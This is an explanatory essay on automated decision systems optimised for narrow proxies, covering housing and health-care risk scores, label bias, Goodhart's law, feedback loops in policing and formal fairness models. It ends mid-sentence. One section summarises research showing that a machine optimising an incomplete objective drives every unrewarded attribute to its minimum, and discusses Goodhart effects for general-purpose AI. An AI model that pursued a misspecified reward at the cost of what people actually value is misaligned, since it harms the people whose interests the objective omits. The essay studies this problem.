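# Automated decision systems optimised for narrow metrics, and who is harmed

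## What automated decision systems optimise and who bears the cost

An automated decision system is software that makes decisions about people, or that scores or ranks them or their options to inform a decision. Hospitals use such systems to pick patients for extra care, tax offices to pick returns for audit, employers to sort applications, and social media companies to order what a user sees. Someone has to choose a number for each system to optimise, such as cost, revenue, arrests or clicks. This number is often a narrow metric, meaning it leaves out some of what matters to the people affected.

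### One housing decision

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has far fewer supported homes than homeless people who qualify for them. In 2019, about 800 places became available while more than 2,000 households were assessed, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026). Since August 2020, the county has used a score from 1 to 10 to help decide who gets a place.

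When a single adult contacts the county's intake service, software pulls their history of shelter stays, jail, psychiatric treatment and benefits from a county database. Four statistical models then each estimate the chance of one event over the next twelve months if the person stays unhoused: a psychiatric hospital stay, a jail booking, four or more emergency-room visits, or another spell of homelessness. Each estimate is converted into points, up to 15 for homelessness and up to 5 for each of the others, and the total is converted into the score. When a home becomes available, a coordinator looks to the highest score on the waiting list. Staff make the final decision and can argue for someone whose score looks wrong. Still, single people who score 10 and families who score 7 or more are the most likely to get a place, because the available homes run out at roughly those scores.

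The intended outcome is what the decision is meant to achieve, here something like sparing people the worst harms of life without a home. No database records that, so the county predicts four events that its records do contain. Each is a target variable (or label), the recorded outcome that developers train a model to predict, and each is also a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the intended outcome. The objective is the quantity that the builders want the system to maximise or minimise. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026), the methodology report for the latest version, names precision as the best measure of performance, meaning the share of households at the top of the list that would go on to suffer these events without housing.

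The developers had good reason to train the models only on people who had not received housing. A high score gets someone a home, and the home prevents the harm, so the records show a person with an alarming history who came to no harm. A model trained on those records would associate an alarming history with low risk. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's decisions shape the data it later learns from.

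The tool's designers had a choice of outcomes to predict. Eticas (2020), a consultancy that reviewed the tool before launch, listed four candidates, including contact with substance-use services, which the launched version dropped. Homelessness was not among the four. For five years, the county ranked homeless people for housing with a score that hardly predicted homelessness. Its accuracy for that outcome was 0.54, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. A 2025 update added homelessness as a target, with half the total weight, and the figure rose to 0.68.

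The update also moved homes from women to men. Men in the county's data have a 38% risk of homelessness within a year, compared with 26% for women. Under the new version, the share of women among single people with the top score falls from 30% to 23%, and the share of high-scoring families headed by women falls from 83% to 71%. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services concludes that the update "does not substantially shift the allocation of resources", which fits the results for race but not those for sex. Whether the women who lose out have a complaint depends on what the homes are meant to achieve. If the aim is to end homelessness, the old score gave men too little priority. The answer is less clear if the aim is to prevent breakdown and hospital stays.

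Calibration is the usual check on a score like this. A score is calibrated when people with the same score have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to. In the updated version, 58% of the people who score 10 become homeless again within the year if they get no housing, so calibration by sex would require that figure to hold for the men and for the women alike. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) writes the gap at a score z as

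E[Y | Z = z, G = 1] − E[Y | Z = z, G = 0],

where Y is the outcome, Z the score and G the group. A perfectly calibrated score has a gap of zero at every z.

The calibration test depends on how Y is defined, however. In Allegheny's data, "homeless" means a shelter stay or contact with outreach workers, so a person who spends the year on relatives' sofas counts as housed. If women do that more often than men, the score could pass the test perfectly and still understate women's need, because the test uses the same records as the training. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) notes that calibration and similar measures assume that the labels faithfully represent what the developers wanted to predict, and that researchers often admit that labels may be biased but rarely measure by how much.

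### Two ways to lose

A distributive harm is a loss of benefits, or an added burden, that falls on some people while others gain or escape it. Either one group loses relative to another, as when women's share of homes goes to men, or the people subject to the system lose to its operator, the organisation that runs it and collects the savings or revenue.

Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* draws a similar distinction between comparative complaints, about how one person fares next to another, and non-comparative ones, in which a person gets less than they are due regardless of how anyone else fares. The match is not exact, but it explains why statistical tests of fairness can miss some harms. Calibration and most other such tests compare groups of users, patients or applicants, so a system that overcharged every group equally would pass them.

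Both forms usually begin with the choice of target. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) gave the argument its standard form, with hiring as the main example. An employer wants "good" employees, but software can only search for people who resemble those with high sales, long tenure or few late arrivals, and reasonable people will disagree about which of these "good" means. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015), submitted to the US employment discrimination regulator, adds that each definition can do more or less harm to legally protected groups, and that an employer who wants to avoid the harm has to consider it from the outset. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) uses punctuality as an example. If poorer people live further out and depend on bad transport, and immigrants are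 on average poorer, then choosing people who are "rarely late" counts against immigrants who may do the job better than anyone else.

*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes a project whose target emerged gradually rather than from a single decision. One of the researchers spent six months inside a company whose subsidiary sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a loan. Managers wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads, which came to mean that a dealer would finance the person. Few dealers shared their decisions, so the team turned to credit scores. Market wisdom held that dealers rejected anyone below 500, so the task became sorting people into above and below 500. Passi and Barocas describe this as a chain of proxies. Each proxy was a sensible response to missing data, but none took into account whether the loan would be any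 good for the borrower. The company halted the project because the predictions were poor, so no borrower was harmed by it. A single case is weak evidence of how often this happens, although the researchers saw similar dynamics in several other projects at the company.

### Three routes to distributive harm

**The proxy fits some groups worse than others.** Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but the records show who was arrested. Where police watch Black neighbourhoods more closely, the same conduct produces more arrests there, and a model that predicts arrest accurately will overstate the danger that Black defendants pose. This is label bias, a gap between the proxy and the intended outcome that varies by group. It is hard to detect because, as Passi and Barocas point out, developers normally test a model on data labelled the same way as the training data, so the error never appears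 in the performance figures. The best-known case is a health-care score that predicted patients' costs instead of their illness.

**The metric is accurate but serves only the operator.** American universities practise financial-aid leveraging: they predict how large a discount would sway each applicant, then spend the aid budget where it brings in the most revenue. Passi and Barocas quote an example in which a university takes a $20,000 scholarship that would cover a poor student's full tuition and splits it into four $5,000 discounts for richer students who would otherwise go elsewhere. Each of the four pays the remaining $15,000 a year, so the university collects $240,000 over four years. The university accurately measures what it wants and gets it, but an equally qualified poor applicant loses the scholarship. Better data would make this harm worse. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) give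 another example in *Against Predictive Optimization*, where the police may want to issue as many speeding tickets as possible while the public wants safer roads.

High overall accuracy can hide poor results for a minority. If a model is right for 95% of a majority of 9,000 people and 60% of a minority of 1,000, its overall accuracy is 91.5%. Training that rewards overall accuracy gives the smaller group little weight.

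Diabetes screening provides a real version. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, used survey data on 18,000 American adults to estimate each person's risk from age and body mass index, and took screening to be worthwhile above a risk of 1.5%. Asian patients whom the model put at 1.15% in fact had diabetes at a rate close to 2%. As a result the model passed over nearly 14% of Asian patients who could expect to benefit from a test, and sent about 9% of white patients for one that would probably cost them more than it was worth. Adding race and ethnicity to the inputs removed the systematic error. (There are respectable reasons to keep race out of medical formulas, and the authors acknowledge them; their point is that leaving it out has a price, and that patients pay it.)

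Barocas and Selbst describe a problem of granularity, in which details that are enough to sort the majority may be too coarse for a minority. An employer who relies on the reputation of an applicant's university will miss skilled people from groups that seldom attend famous ones. A calibrated score can still have this problem. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) describes how one could give a group's low-risk and high-risk members the same score, the group's average. The score would remain calibrated, but a lender who used it could reject every reliable borrower in the group.

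People often confuse two other failures with these. One is unrepresentative data. Developers built the Ohio Risk Assessment System on a small sample of defendants in Ohio, but courts across the United States use it. Wang and colleagues show that a large sample can be unrepresentative too. Their example, the Public Safety Assessment, drew on 1.5 million cases from some 300 jurisdictions. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those cases, so its thresholds recommend detaining too many people. The remedy is data from the places that use the tool. Such data would not solve the problem of using arrests to measure crime, since local arrest records share the flaw. Nor would more patients have helped in the diabetes example, where the model lacked a relevant input.

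The other problem is inaccuracy. In 2017 the health software company Epic released a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and claimed a ranking accuracy between 0.76 and 0.83 on the same scale as the housing score. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before a 2021 study measured its accuracy at 0.63. Patients could reasonably complain about that, but a missed case of sepsis is bad for both the patient and the hospital, and nobody gains at anyone else's expense, except perhaps the vendor. In practice, a single system can have several of these problems at once.

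### Goodhart's law and the ranked feed

Goodhart's law holds that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The familiar cause is gaming. Wang and colleagues mention people who take out store credit cards to raise their credit score without improving their ability to repay, and note that this benefits those with the knowledge and access to do it. A measure can also fail without gaming. A system that picks the highest values of a proxy will pick some cases where the intended outcome is high and others where the proxy is high for some other reason. The more selective the system is, the more those other reasons can matter.

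A social media feed can have the same problem as a score that allocates care. Engagement-based ranking orders content by the predicted chance that a user will click, reply, share or keep watching. The intended outcome is content that the user finds worthwhile, but the score is trained on recorded behaviour such as clicks, and only a few posts fit at the top of a screen. A post may have a high predicted click rate because it is infuriating, just as a patient may have high predicted costs because of expensive habits of treatment rather than severe illness. Both systems allocate scarce places by the predicted score, regardless of why it is high.

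The analogy has limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats software that allocates benefits and burdens separately from software that provides information, such as search engines, and a bad post does far less harm than a missed diagnosis. A feed also takes its labels from the behaviour of the people it serves. Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which are inferred from behaviour, from stated preferences, which people report when asked. An operator that earns money from attention has a strong reason to rely on revealed preferences, so a feed can benefit its operator even when behaviour is a poor proxy for what users want.

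### Kinds of evidence

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulated a city where Black residents live further from the courthouse and the budget for rides to court is $10,000. Spending the money to get as many extra people to court as possible yields 730 appearances, with about 30% of the rides going to Black residents. An even split yields 710. These figures follow from the model's assumptions and don't show how large the trade-off is in any actual city.

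An audit is a systematic test of a system's outputs. Auditors with access to internal records can compare scores with outcomes the system was not trained on and check how the scores affect decisions. Cheng, Drayton and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing*, did this in Allegheny County. Before the new score was introduced, white clients received services at higher rates. Afterwards, scores were similar across racial groups and decisions followed them more closely, but the researchers found no evidence that the gap in services had narrowed. They attributed this partly to eligibility factors such as veteran status, and partly to a back-up questionnaire for people with limited records. Staff used the questionnaire about twice as often for white clients, and the higher of the two scores counted. An audit of the main score alone would have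 missed the questionnaire's effect. However, operators decide who gets access to internal records, and one of the study's authors led the tool's development.

Outsiders can test a system without permission, for instance by submitting applications that differ in one detail and comparing the decisions. They can establish that the outputs differ, but usually not which target or input is responsible. Randomised experiments provide the best evidence of cause. If some users are randomly assigned a feed ranked by clicks and others a chronological feed, a later difference between the groups comes from the ranking, at least for those users over that period. The result may not hold if the whole platform switches, because the people who write the posts would adapt too.

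Public inquiries and court cases can obtain evidence that researchers rarely see, including internal emails, rejected alternatives, and sworn testimony about what managers knew. They are therefore the strongest source on whether an operator understood whom its metric was harming. But because they follow disasters and disputes, they are weak evidence of how often such systems go wrong.

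## What formal models show about incomplete objectives

A formal model is a simplified, invented situation in which all the rules are stated. Researchers can use it to prove that a certain harm follows from certain assumptions, and often to show which assumption is responsible. The simplest useful model needs only arithmetic.

### Perfect prediction of the wrong quantity

A health programme has 100 places for two groups of patients, A and B. Each group contains 50 people with a need of 10 on some agreed scale and 100 people with a need of 9. Everyone else needs less. Hospitals spend $1,000 per unit of need on people in A but only $800 on people in B, perhaps because people in B live further from a hospital or have worse insurance.

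| Group and need | People | Spending per person | Places if ranked by need | Places if ranked by spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, need 10 | 50 | $10,000 | 50 | 50 |
| A, need 9 | 100 | $9,000 | 0 | 50 |
| B, need 10 | 50 | $8,000 | 50 | 0 |
| B, need 9 | 100 | $7,200 | 0 | 0 |

Ranking by need gives each group 50 places, while ranking by spending gives all 100 to A, even if the software predicts every patient's spending exactly. The 50 sickest people in B lose their places to 50 healthier people in A.

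This barely shows in the programme's totals. The combined need of the people it serves is 1,000 under the fair ranking and 950 under the other, a drop of 5%, while B's share of the places falls from half to zero. The score is also perfectly calibrated for spending, since everyone with a predicted cost of $9,000 does cost $9,000.

The harm doesn't grow steadily with the spending gap. If hospitals spent $950 per unit of need on B, its sickest members would cost $9,500, which would rank them above people in A with 9 units of need, and each group would get 50 places. Below $900, B would get none. The harm depends on how many people are close to the cut-off, so a small label bias can be harmless in one programme and exclude a whole group from another.

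### Objectives that leave something out

The spending score gives B's needs less weight, while *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies objectives that omit something entirely. In its model, a machine acts on behalf of a person who cares about L attributes of the world, but the machine's reward depends on only J of them, where J is smaller than L. More of any attribute is better, but they all draw on the same limited resources.

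A state of the world is a list s of L numbers. The person's utility U(s) and the use of resources C(s) both rise with every number on the list. Only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible.

If the machine settles on a final state, every unrewarded attribute is at its lowest possible value in that state. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could reduce it slightly, put the freed resources into a rewarded attribute and score higher, so the state would not be final.

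Optimising an incomplete objective isn't always disastrous. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. If no attribute can go below zero, the best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system rewarded only for revenue and engagement quality ends up with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1. That is a loss of about 30%, and it can't grow because the other two attributes are already at zero. In the paper's own simulation, total utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell, so an operator who checked early would have been encouraged.

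For utility to fall without limit, two conditions must hold. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or worse than any chosen level. (Formally, for every utility level u, the set of possible states with U(s) ≥ u is compact, meaning closed and bounded.) Diminishing returns guarantee this if the benefit from putting one more unit of resources into an attribute shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows, U and C are sums with a separate term for each attribute, and raising an attribute always uses at least some minimum of resources. Second, at least one unrewarded attribute must be able to fall far enough to cause this loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under both conditions, optimising any incomplete objective eventually takes utility below any given level, whatever method the machine uses.

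Formal models also offer two ways to avoid the harm from an incomplete objective. The first is for the machine to leave the unrewarded attributes unchanged, so that any gain in its reward is a real gain. This is hard because nobody has a full list of what to leave alone. The second is for the person to keep revising the objective, each time rewarding the attributes that currently yield the most utility per unit of resources. This guarantees improvement for as long as some attributes matter more than others, provided that the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with the pace of the revisions. If the machine might waste resources, the only safe policy is to switch it off at once, which gains nothing. Combining the two methods leads to the best possible state.

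Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a single person with a single set of preferences, and leave the problem of combining several people's preferences to future work. If the L attributes were read as the interests of different people, say A's health, B's health and the operator's revenue, the theorem would describe a distributive harm, in which the people whom the objective omits end up as badly off as the system can make them. This is an interpretation, not the paper's claim. The difference between one person and several matters most for the escape that relies on revision. The person in the model revises the objective because the neglected attributes are their own, whereas an operator with growing revenue may see no reason to revise a system that neglects the interests of strangers.

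### Goodhart effects and the tails of the error

A metric can also fail because it contains error, even if it omits nothing in particular. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, write this as

M = G + ξ,

where G is the goal, M is the metric and ξ is the gap between them. To represent optimisation, they keep only the cases in which M exceeds a threshold m, and then raise m. What they want to know is how the average of G changes among the cases that remain.

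They distinguish four outcomes. With no Goodhart effect, the goal rises to its maximum and the metric stays informative. With a benign effect, the goal still reaches its maximum, but the metric gradually loses its correlation with the goal among the cases that remain after selection. With a weak effect, the goal stops rising before it reaches its maximum. With a strong effect, the goal falls to its minimum, so harder selection makes things worse.

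Which of these happens depends largely on tails, meaning how common extreme values are. Adult height has a light tail, since nobody is three times as tall as the average, while wealth has a heavy one. When a case scores extremely high on the metric, either the goal or the error must be extremely high, and the one with the heavier tail is more likely to be the cause.

In an invented example, need in a population of a million follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so almost nobody is above 5. The score equals need, except that a clerical error adds 10 points for 100 people picked at random. A programme that admits the 10,000 people with the highest scores works well, because their average need is about 2.6. A programme that uses the same score but admits only the top 100 selects exactly the people affected by the error, whose average need is about 0.

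Earlier work assumed that the error has nothing to do with the goal. On that assumption, a light-tailed error is harmless or benign, and a heavy-tailed error combined with a light-tailed goal produces the weak effect, which gets worse as the error's tail gets thicker. If both tails are heavy, the result depends on which is heavier. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption and work through two cases. When goal and error both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error, the average goal above a high threshold is approximately

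(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × m,

where a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. With a = 4, b = 1 and c = 0, each extra point on the threshold brings about 0.8 of a point of real improvement. This is the benign case, and it survives a relationship between goal and error.

In the other case, the error has a heavy tail and large errors tend to occur where the goal is low. The average value of the goal then shrinks in proportion to 1/m^(k−1), where m is the threshold and a larger k means a lighter tail. If the threshold rises tenfold, the goal falls to a hundredth of its value when k is 3 and to a thousandth when k is 4. A lighter tail therefore makes the decline faster, the reverse of what happens when error and goal are unrelated. The outcome depends on both the tail of the error and how the error is related to the goal.

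Maier, Maier and David argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) that under strong optimisation the strong effect is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI, and that nobody can locate the turning point in advance. The claim about the turning point is persuasive where the goal isn't recorded, because the distribution of the error is then unknown too. The claim about the default is weaker, because bell curves are about the most common assumption in statistics and they give the benign result. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of how common heavy tails are in practice. The theorems also describe a selection threshold that rises without limit. Allegheny County's housing score selects only mildly by that standard, while a feed that shows the top few posts from a large pool is closer to the limit.

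All these results are about the average of the goal, which can hide who gets what. Suppose the health programme had only 50 places. Ranking by spending would fill them with the 50 people in A whose need is 10. The average need of those admitted would be as high as possible, but B would still get nothing.

### When more information makes a score worse

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that useless inputs can do harm when a model's label is biased. Developers often give a model all the data they have, on the theory that such inputs are harmless.

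Suppose two people each have two past arrests, but one lives where the police detect half of all offences and the other where they detect a fifth. Two arrests suggest about four offences in the first area and about ten in the second, so the person in the more heavily policed area has probably offended less. But a model that predicts arrests will give that person the higher score if neighbourhood is an input, because past arrests are a noisy guide to future ones and the same conduct leads to more arrests where there are more police. Adding neighbourhood therefore makes the model better at predicting arrests but worse at predicting crime.

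The general rule is that a developer should leave out an input if, among people who are alike on all the other inputs, it is correlated with the label and the intended outcome in opposite directions. The proof covers models in which the input enters linearly. If the label differs from the intended outcome only by random noise, extra information helps as usual. The rule is therefore consistent with Chohlas-Wood and colleagues' diabetes model, which improved when they added race and ethnicity, because the label was diabetes itself.

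Applying the rule requires knowing a correlation with something that nobody has recorded. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues faced this problem with data on 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county. The data included later arrests but not later offending, which they had to simulate under a range of assumptions. The model without location predicted offending better if people arrested in heavily policed areas offend less than otherwise similar people, and worse if they offend sufficiently more. These simulations can't settle whether a real court tool should use location, but they show what someone would have to assume about offending to justify leaving it out.

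The health data supported a firmer conclusion because they included a measure of illness. The researchers trained two models to predict the next year's medical costs, one with 150 inputs and the other with 128, leaving out past costs and demographic details. At every programme size they tried, using the smaller model enrolled more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients. The data were a synthetic copy of hospital records, built to preserve their patterns, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its exact size.

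Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, deliberately introduced bias into the training data from seven datasets. They removed members of a disadvantaged group or changed the group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones, and varied how strongly the other inputs revealed who belonged to the group. They then tested the models on data without the added errors. Removing people did less damage than the research literature usually assumes. Biased labels could do far more damage when other inputs revealed who was in the group. This makes sense because a model can only reproduce a bias against a group if it can tell, at least roughly, who is in it. Deleting the column that records race or sex doesn't prevent this when names or browsing histories reveal the same information.

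### Systems that learn from their own effects

In the models so far, the system decides once. Most real systems retrain on new data, which opens the way to feedback loops.

Developers usually train a model to minimise its average loss, where loss measures how badly it does for each user. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, simulated a service that does this again in every round. Two groups start with 1,000 users each, another 1,000 join each group per round, and users quit in proportion to the errors they experience. A simple rule exists that would serve both groups accurately, and the service starts out close to it. Then by chance one group gets slightly more errors. Slightly more of its members quit, and they count for slightly less in the next average. After 500 rounds almost none of the data comes from that group,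 and the service works badly for it. (Newcomers keep arriving, so the group dwindles as a share of users and never quite disappears.)

A simplified model from the same paper shows why an even split can be unstable. A service must choose a single number, which one group wants to be 1 and the other wants to be −1. Each user's loss is the squared distance from the number they want. When the groups are equal, the choice with the lowest average loss is 0, and everyone has a loss of 1. If the group that wants 1 grows to 55% of users, the best choice moves to 0.1, which cuts that group's loss to 0.81 and raises the other's to 1.21. If the fraction of users who stay is e^(−loss), 44% of the larger group stay, compared with 30% of the smaller. Close to the even split, a small gap in numbers grows by about 10% each round. If users were less sensitive to errors, the gap would close on its own.

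As a remedy, Hashimoto and colleagues propose minimising the worst loss over all moderate reweightings of the data. In practice, training ignores users with small losses and gives extra weight to those with large ones, so the developer doesn't need to know who belongs to which group. They tested this on text autocompletion. Paid online workers retyped tweets, some in African American English and some in standard American English, and answered questions about the software. The researchers then used the answers to simulate repeated retraining. For the African American English tweets, median satisfaction was 4.0 out of 5 with the method and 3.7 without it, and retention was 85% instead of 70%. The other group did slightly worse.

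Hashimoto and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for loans, criminal justice or admissions, because the users with the largest losses may not be the groups that have historically faced discrimination. The feedback loop they model also depends on people being able to stop using the system. Users of a speech recogniser can do that, but defendants and benefit claimants can't opt out of a risk score.

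*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses an urn to model a feedback loop in police data. The urn holds red balls for one area and black balls for another, with the number of each based on the crimes recorded in each area. Each day someone draws a ball, sends the only officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

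Suppose first that both areas have the same crime rate. In the long run, each area's share of patrols settles at a random level that depends on the starting counts. With one ball of each colour at the start, every split from 0 to 100% is equally likely. The system never detects that the crime rates are equal, because it collects little data on the area that police seldom patrol.

If a visit turns up a crime 10% of the time in one area and 11% of the time in the other, all patrols eventually go to the second area with probability 1. Each crime found there makes the next visit there more likely, so the small difference compounds. The paper's standard is that patrols should be proportional to crime, which would split them about 48 to 52.

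Reports from residents soften the effect, since people can call the police from places where no officer is patrolling. Suppose reported and discovered crimes count equally. Under the paper's formula, if two areas have crime rates of 10% and 11%, the safer one gets 46.4% of patrols instead of the 47.6% that would match its share of crime, a negligible difference. If the rates are 10% and 30%, it gets 17.7% instead of 25%. The distortion is therefore worst where crime rates differ most, which is where predictive policing is supposed to be useful. The formula also relies on the generous assumption that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere.

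Ensign and colleagues then ran simulations with drug-crime records from Oakland, California. One neighbourhood had 609 recorded incidents and another had 7, although estimates based on health surveys put daily drug use at 3.69 incidents in the first and 2.36 in the second. If patrols were allocated in proportion to drug use, 61% would go to the first neighbourhood. The urn model, using only discovered crimes, sent every patrol there. An implementation of PredPol, a commercial program that several American police forces have used, produced results that varied widely between runs.

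The proposed fix is to discard some of the records. If the police spend 90% of their time in one area, the system discards 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other. In simulations, this brought patrols back to roughly the right proportions. But the method assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go, and according to the paper it may fail if they don't. It would fail if police searched more people in one area than in the other for the same conduct.

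A prediction can also come true because of the decision it leads to. For example, borrowers might default 10% of the time at 8% interest and 20% of the time at 15%, because the larger payments are harder to meet. A lender whose model predicts a 20% default rate charges 15%, and 20% of the borrowers default. If the model had predicted 10%, the lender would have charged 8%, and 10% would have defaulted. Both predictions are perfectly calibrated. If the model predicted 20% for one group and 10% for an identical group, each group's default rate would match its prediction, so checking accuracy against the lender's records would never expose the problem. To detect it, the lender would have to offer the lower rate to some of the borrowers with a 20% prediction and see how many defaulted.

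Maier and colleagues call this performativity, the established term for any system's effect on the data its operator uses to judge it. Their example is a recommender whose suggestions change what users like. The effect can also make a prediction fail, as when a high score in Allegheny County gets someone a home.

### The case for keeping the best predictor

All this might suggest that fairness belongs inside the predictor, for instance by hiding race from it or by adding constraints to its training. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, reach the opposite conclusion. They imagine a planner who admits people to a programme with limited places and may value benefits to a disadvantaged group more highly than benefits to others. The planner maximises

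Σ ψ_g · θ*(g, w) · t(g, w) · P(g, w).

Here g is a person's group and w is their other characteristics. For people with a given g and w, θ* is the average intended outcome, t is the chance of admission and P is the share of the population. The planner gives group g the weight ψ_g.

The best policy is to rank people by the most accurate prediction available and admit those above a threshold, with a lower threshold for the group given more weight. The weights affect only the thresholds, so planners would train the same predictor however much they care about equality. That predictor would use every input, including group membership, because discarding information would make it harder to find the people in each group who stand to gain the most.

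Rambachan and colleagues show that this holds even when the label is biased. The planner first predicts the label as accurately as possible, then converts the prediction into the intended outcome using her beliefs about how the two are related. In the health programme, she would predict spending, then divide by 1,000 for people in A and by 800 for people in B to get each person's need. Each group would get its 50 places. She couldn't do this conversion without group membership in the data.

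This also explains why their result is compatible with that of Zanger-Tishler and colleagues, in whose model developers use the predicted label directly as the score. Knowing the neighbourhood is useful to someone who then corrects for the density of policing, but it can do harm without that correction.

The allocation therefore depends entirely on how the planner converts spending into need. Suppose she believes that hospitals spend $900 per unit of need on B, when the truth is $800. She will estimate the need of the sickest people in B at 8.9, just below the 9s in A, so B will again get no places even though she has corrected half of the bias. More spending records won't help her, because they contain no information about need beyond what she already assumes. In the model, the conversion rests on her prior beliefs.

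*A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) shows what can happen when a developer improves the predictor but skips the conversion. Mhasawade and colleagues trained a model to predict costs on the same synthetic hospital data, which covers 48,784 patient-years. When the model did not use race as an input, white patients had higher costs than Black patients with the same score, but Black patients had more chronic conditions. A developer who looked only at costs would conclude that the score was unfair to white patients and would add race to fix it. When Mhasawade and colleagues added race, costs at the programme's referral threshold evened out, but the gap in chronic conditions grew wider.

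They could see this only because the data also included the number of chronic conditions, which they took to be an unbiased measure. That measure may also be biased, because a condition enters the records only when a doctor diagnoses it, and people with poor access to care get fewer diagnoses. If Black patients' conditions go unrecorded more often, the true gap is larger than the measured one. Mhasawade and colleagues leave open how anyone could identify a biased label without either an unbiased measure for comparison or enough knowledge of the field to explain how the bias arises.

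Rambachan and colleagues acknowledge that their argument assumes everyone agrees on which outcome to predict. They mention hiring, where people may disagree about what makes a good employee, and the health-cost case, where the provider cared about costs. Their argument is strong as advice to someone who already has the right goal. It is of little use to the poor applicant who loses a scholarship to four richer applicants, because the university in that example predicts exactly what it wants to know.

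The second half of their paper considers private firms, some of which want to discriminate. They show that a regulator who can see a firm's data, training procedure and decision rule can let the firm use any characteristic that predicts the outcome and still eliminate discrimination. But the model assumes that firms also profit from the same outcome that society values, and that the groups have the same average outcome once their other characteristics are equal. The result therefore covers prejudice, but not a firm's choice of a metric that benefits it at other people's expense.

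### What the records cannot reveal

In a second version of the health programme, hospitals treat everyone alike and spend $1,000 per unit of need on both groups, but the people in B are healthier. Its sickest 50 members have a need of 8, and the next 100 have a need of 7.2. The spending records are identical to those in the original example. Giving all 100 places to A is now correct, and the planner who divides B's spending by 800 would take 50 places away from sicker people in A.

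Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, state that if bias enters through the way people frame a question, collect data or measure an outcome, a model can predict the recorded data accurately and still be systematically wrong about a group. Nobody can detect this from the recorded data without knowing how the bias came about. Comparing the model's accuracy between groups doesn't solve the problem. Even the best possible model for each group will usually be more accurate for some groups than for others, because their circumstances differ, so a difference in accuracy, or the lack of one, is poor evidence of whether a model is fair.

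Pfohl and colleagues also argue that fairness depends on how a policy affects people's lives, not on the model alone. Most of the quantities needed to judge this have to come from outside the mathematics: how much less hospitals spend on one group at equal need, how many people quit a service that keeps failing them, and how often staff overrule a score. Nobody could have predicted the effect of Allegheny's back-up questionnaire from a theorem about scores. Nor can anyone use these models alone to determine whether a health programme would do more good by improving its ranking or by paying for more places, because that depends on what each costs. Telling the two versions of the programme apart would require a measure of illness that doesn't depend on hospital spending, such as blood tests.

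## Audits of health care and transplant scores

American hospitals run programmes much like the invented one with 100 places. "High-risk care management" gives people with complicated illnesses a team of nurses and extra appointments with their usual doctor. Places are expensive, so hospitals and insurers use commercial software to decide who should get one. Such tools score about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, audited one of the largest. They had access, rare for outside researchers, to the score's inputs, its target variable, and medical records, including blood tests, that showed how ill the patients turned out to be.

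### Equal scores, unequal illness

The records covered primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Of these patients, 6,079 described themselves as Black and 43,539 as white, and all had insurance. Each year the software scored every patient using the previous year's insurance claims, which listed age, sex, diagnoses, drugs and costs. It did not use race. The hospital automatically put patients above the 97th percentile forward for the programme and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

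At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. The researchers also looked at test results, which don't depend on a diagnosis. At the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, worse kidney function, more severe anaemia and worse diabetes. Their HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Based on earlier research, that implies a 30% difference in mortality. People who stay away from doctors don't get tested, so test results are incomplete too, but here they show the same pattern as the diagnoses.

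The developers had trained the software to predict each patient's total medical spending in the coming year, and its predictions were about equally well calibrated for Black and white patients. At the median score, spending was $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, it was $35,541 and $34,059, respectively.

Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients generated $1,801 less spending a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The gap was $1,144 when the researchers held the specific conditions constant, so part of the $1,801 reflects which illnesses people had. Black patients also had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, but had more emergency visits and dialysis. The researchers list likely reasons, including transport, time off work, discrimination by doctors and distrust of them, but they did not measure how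 much each contributed.

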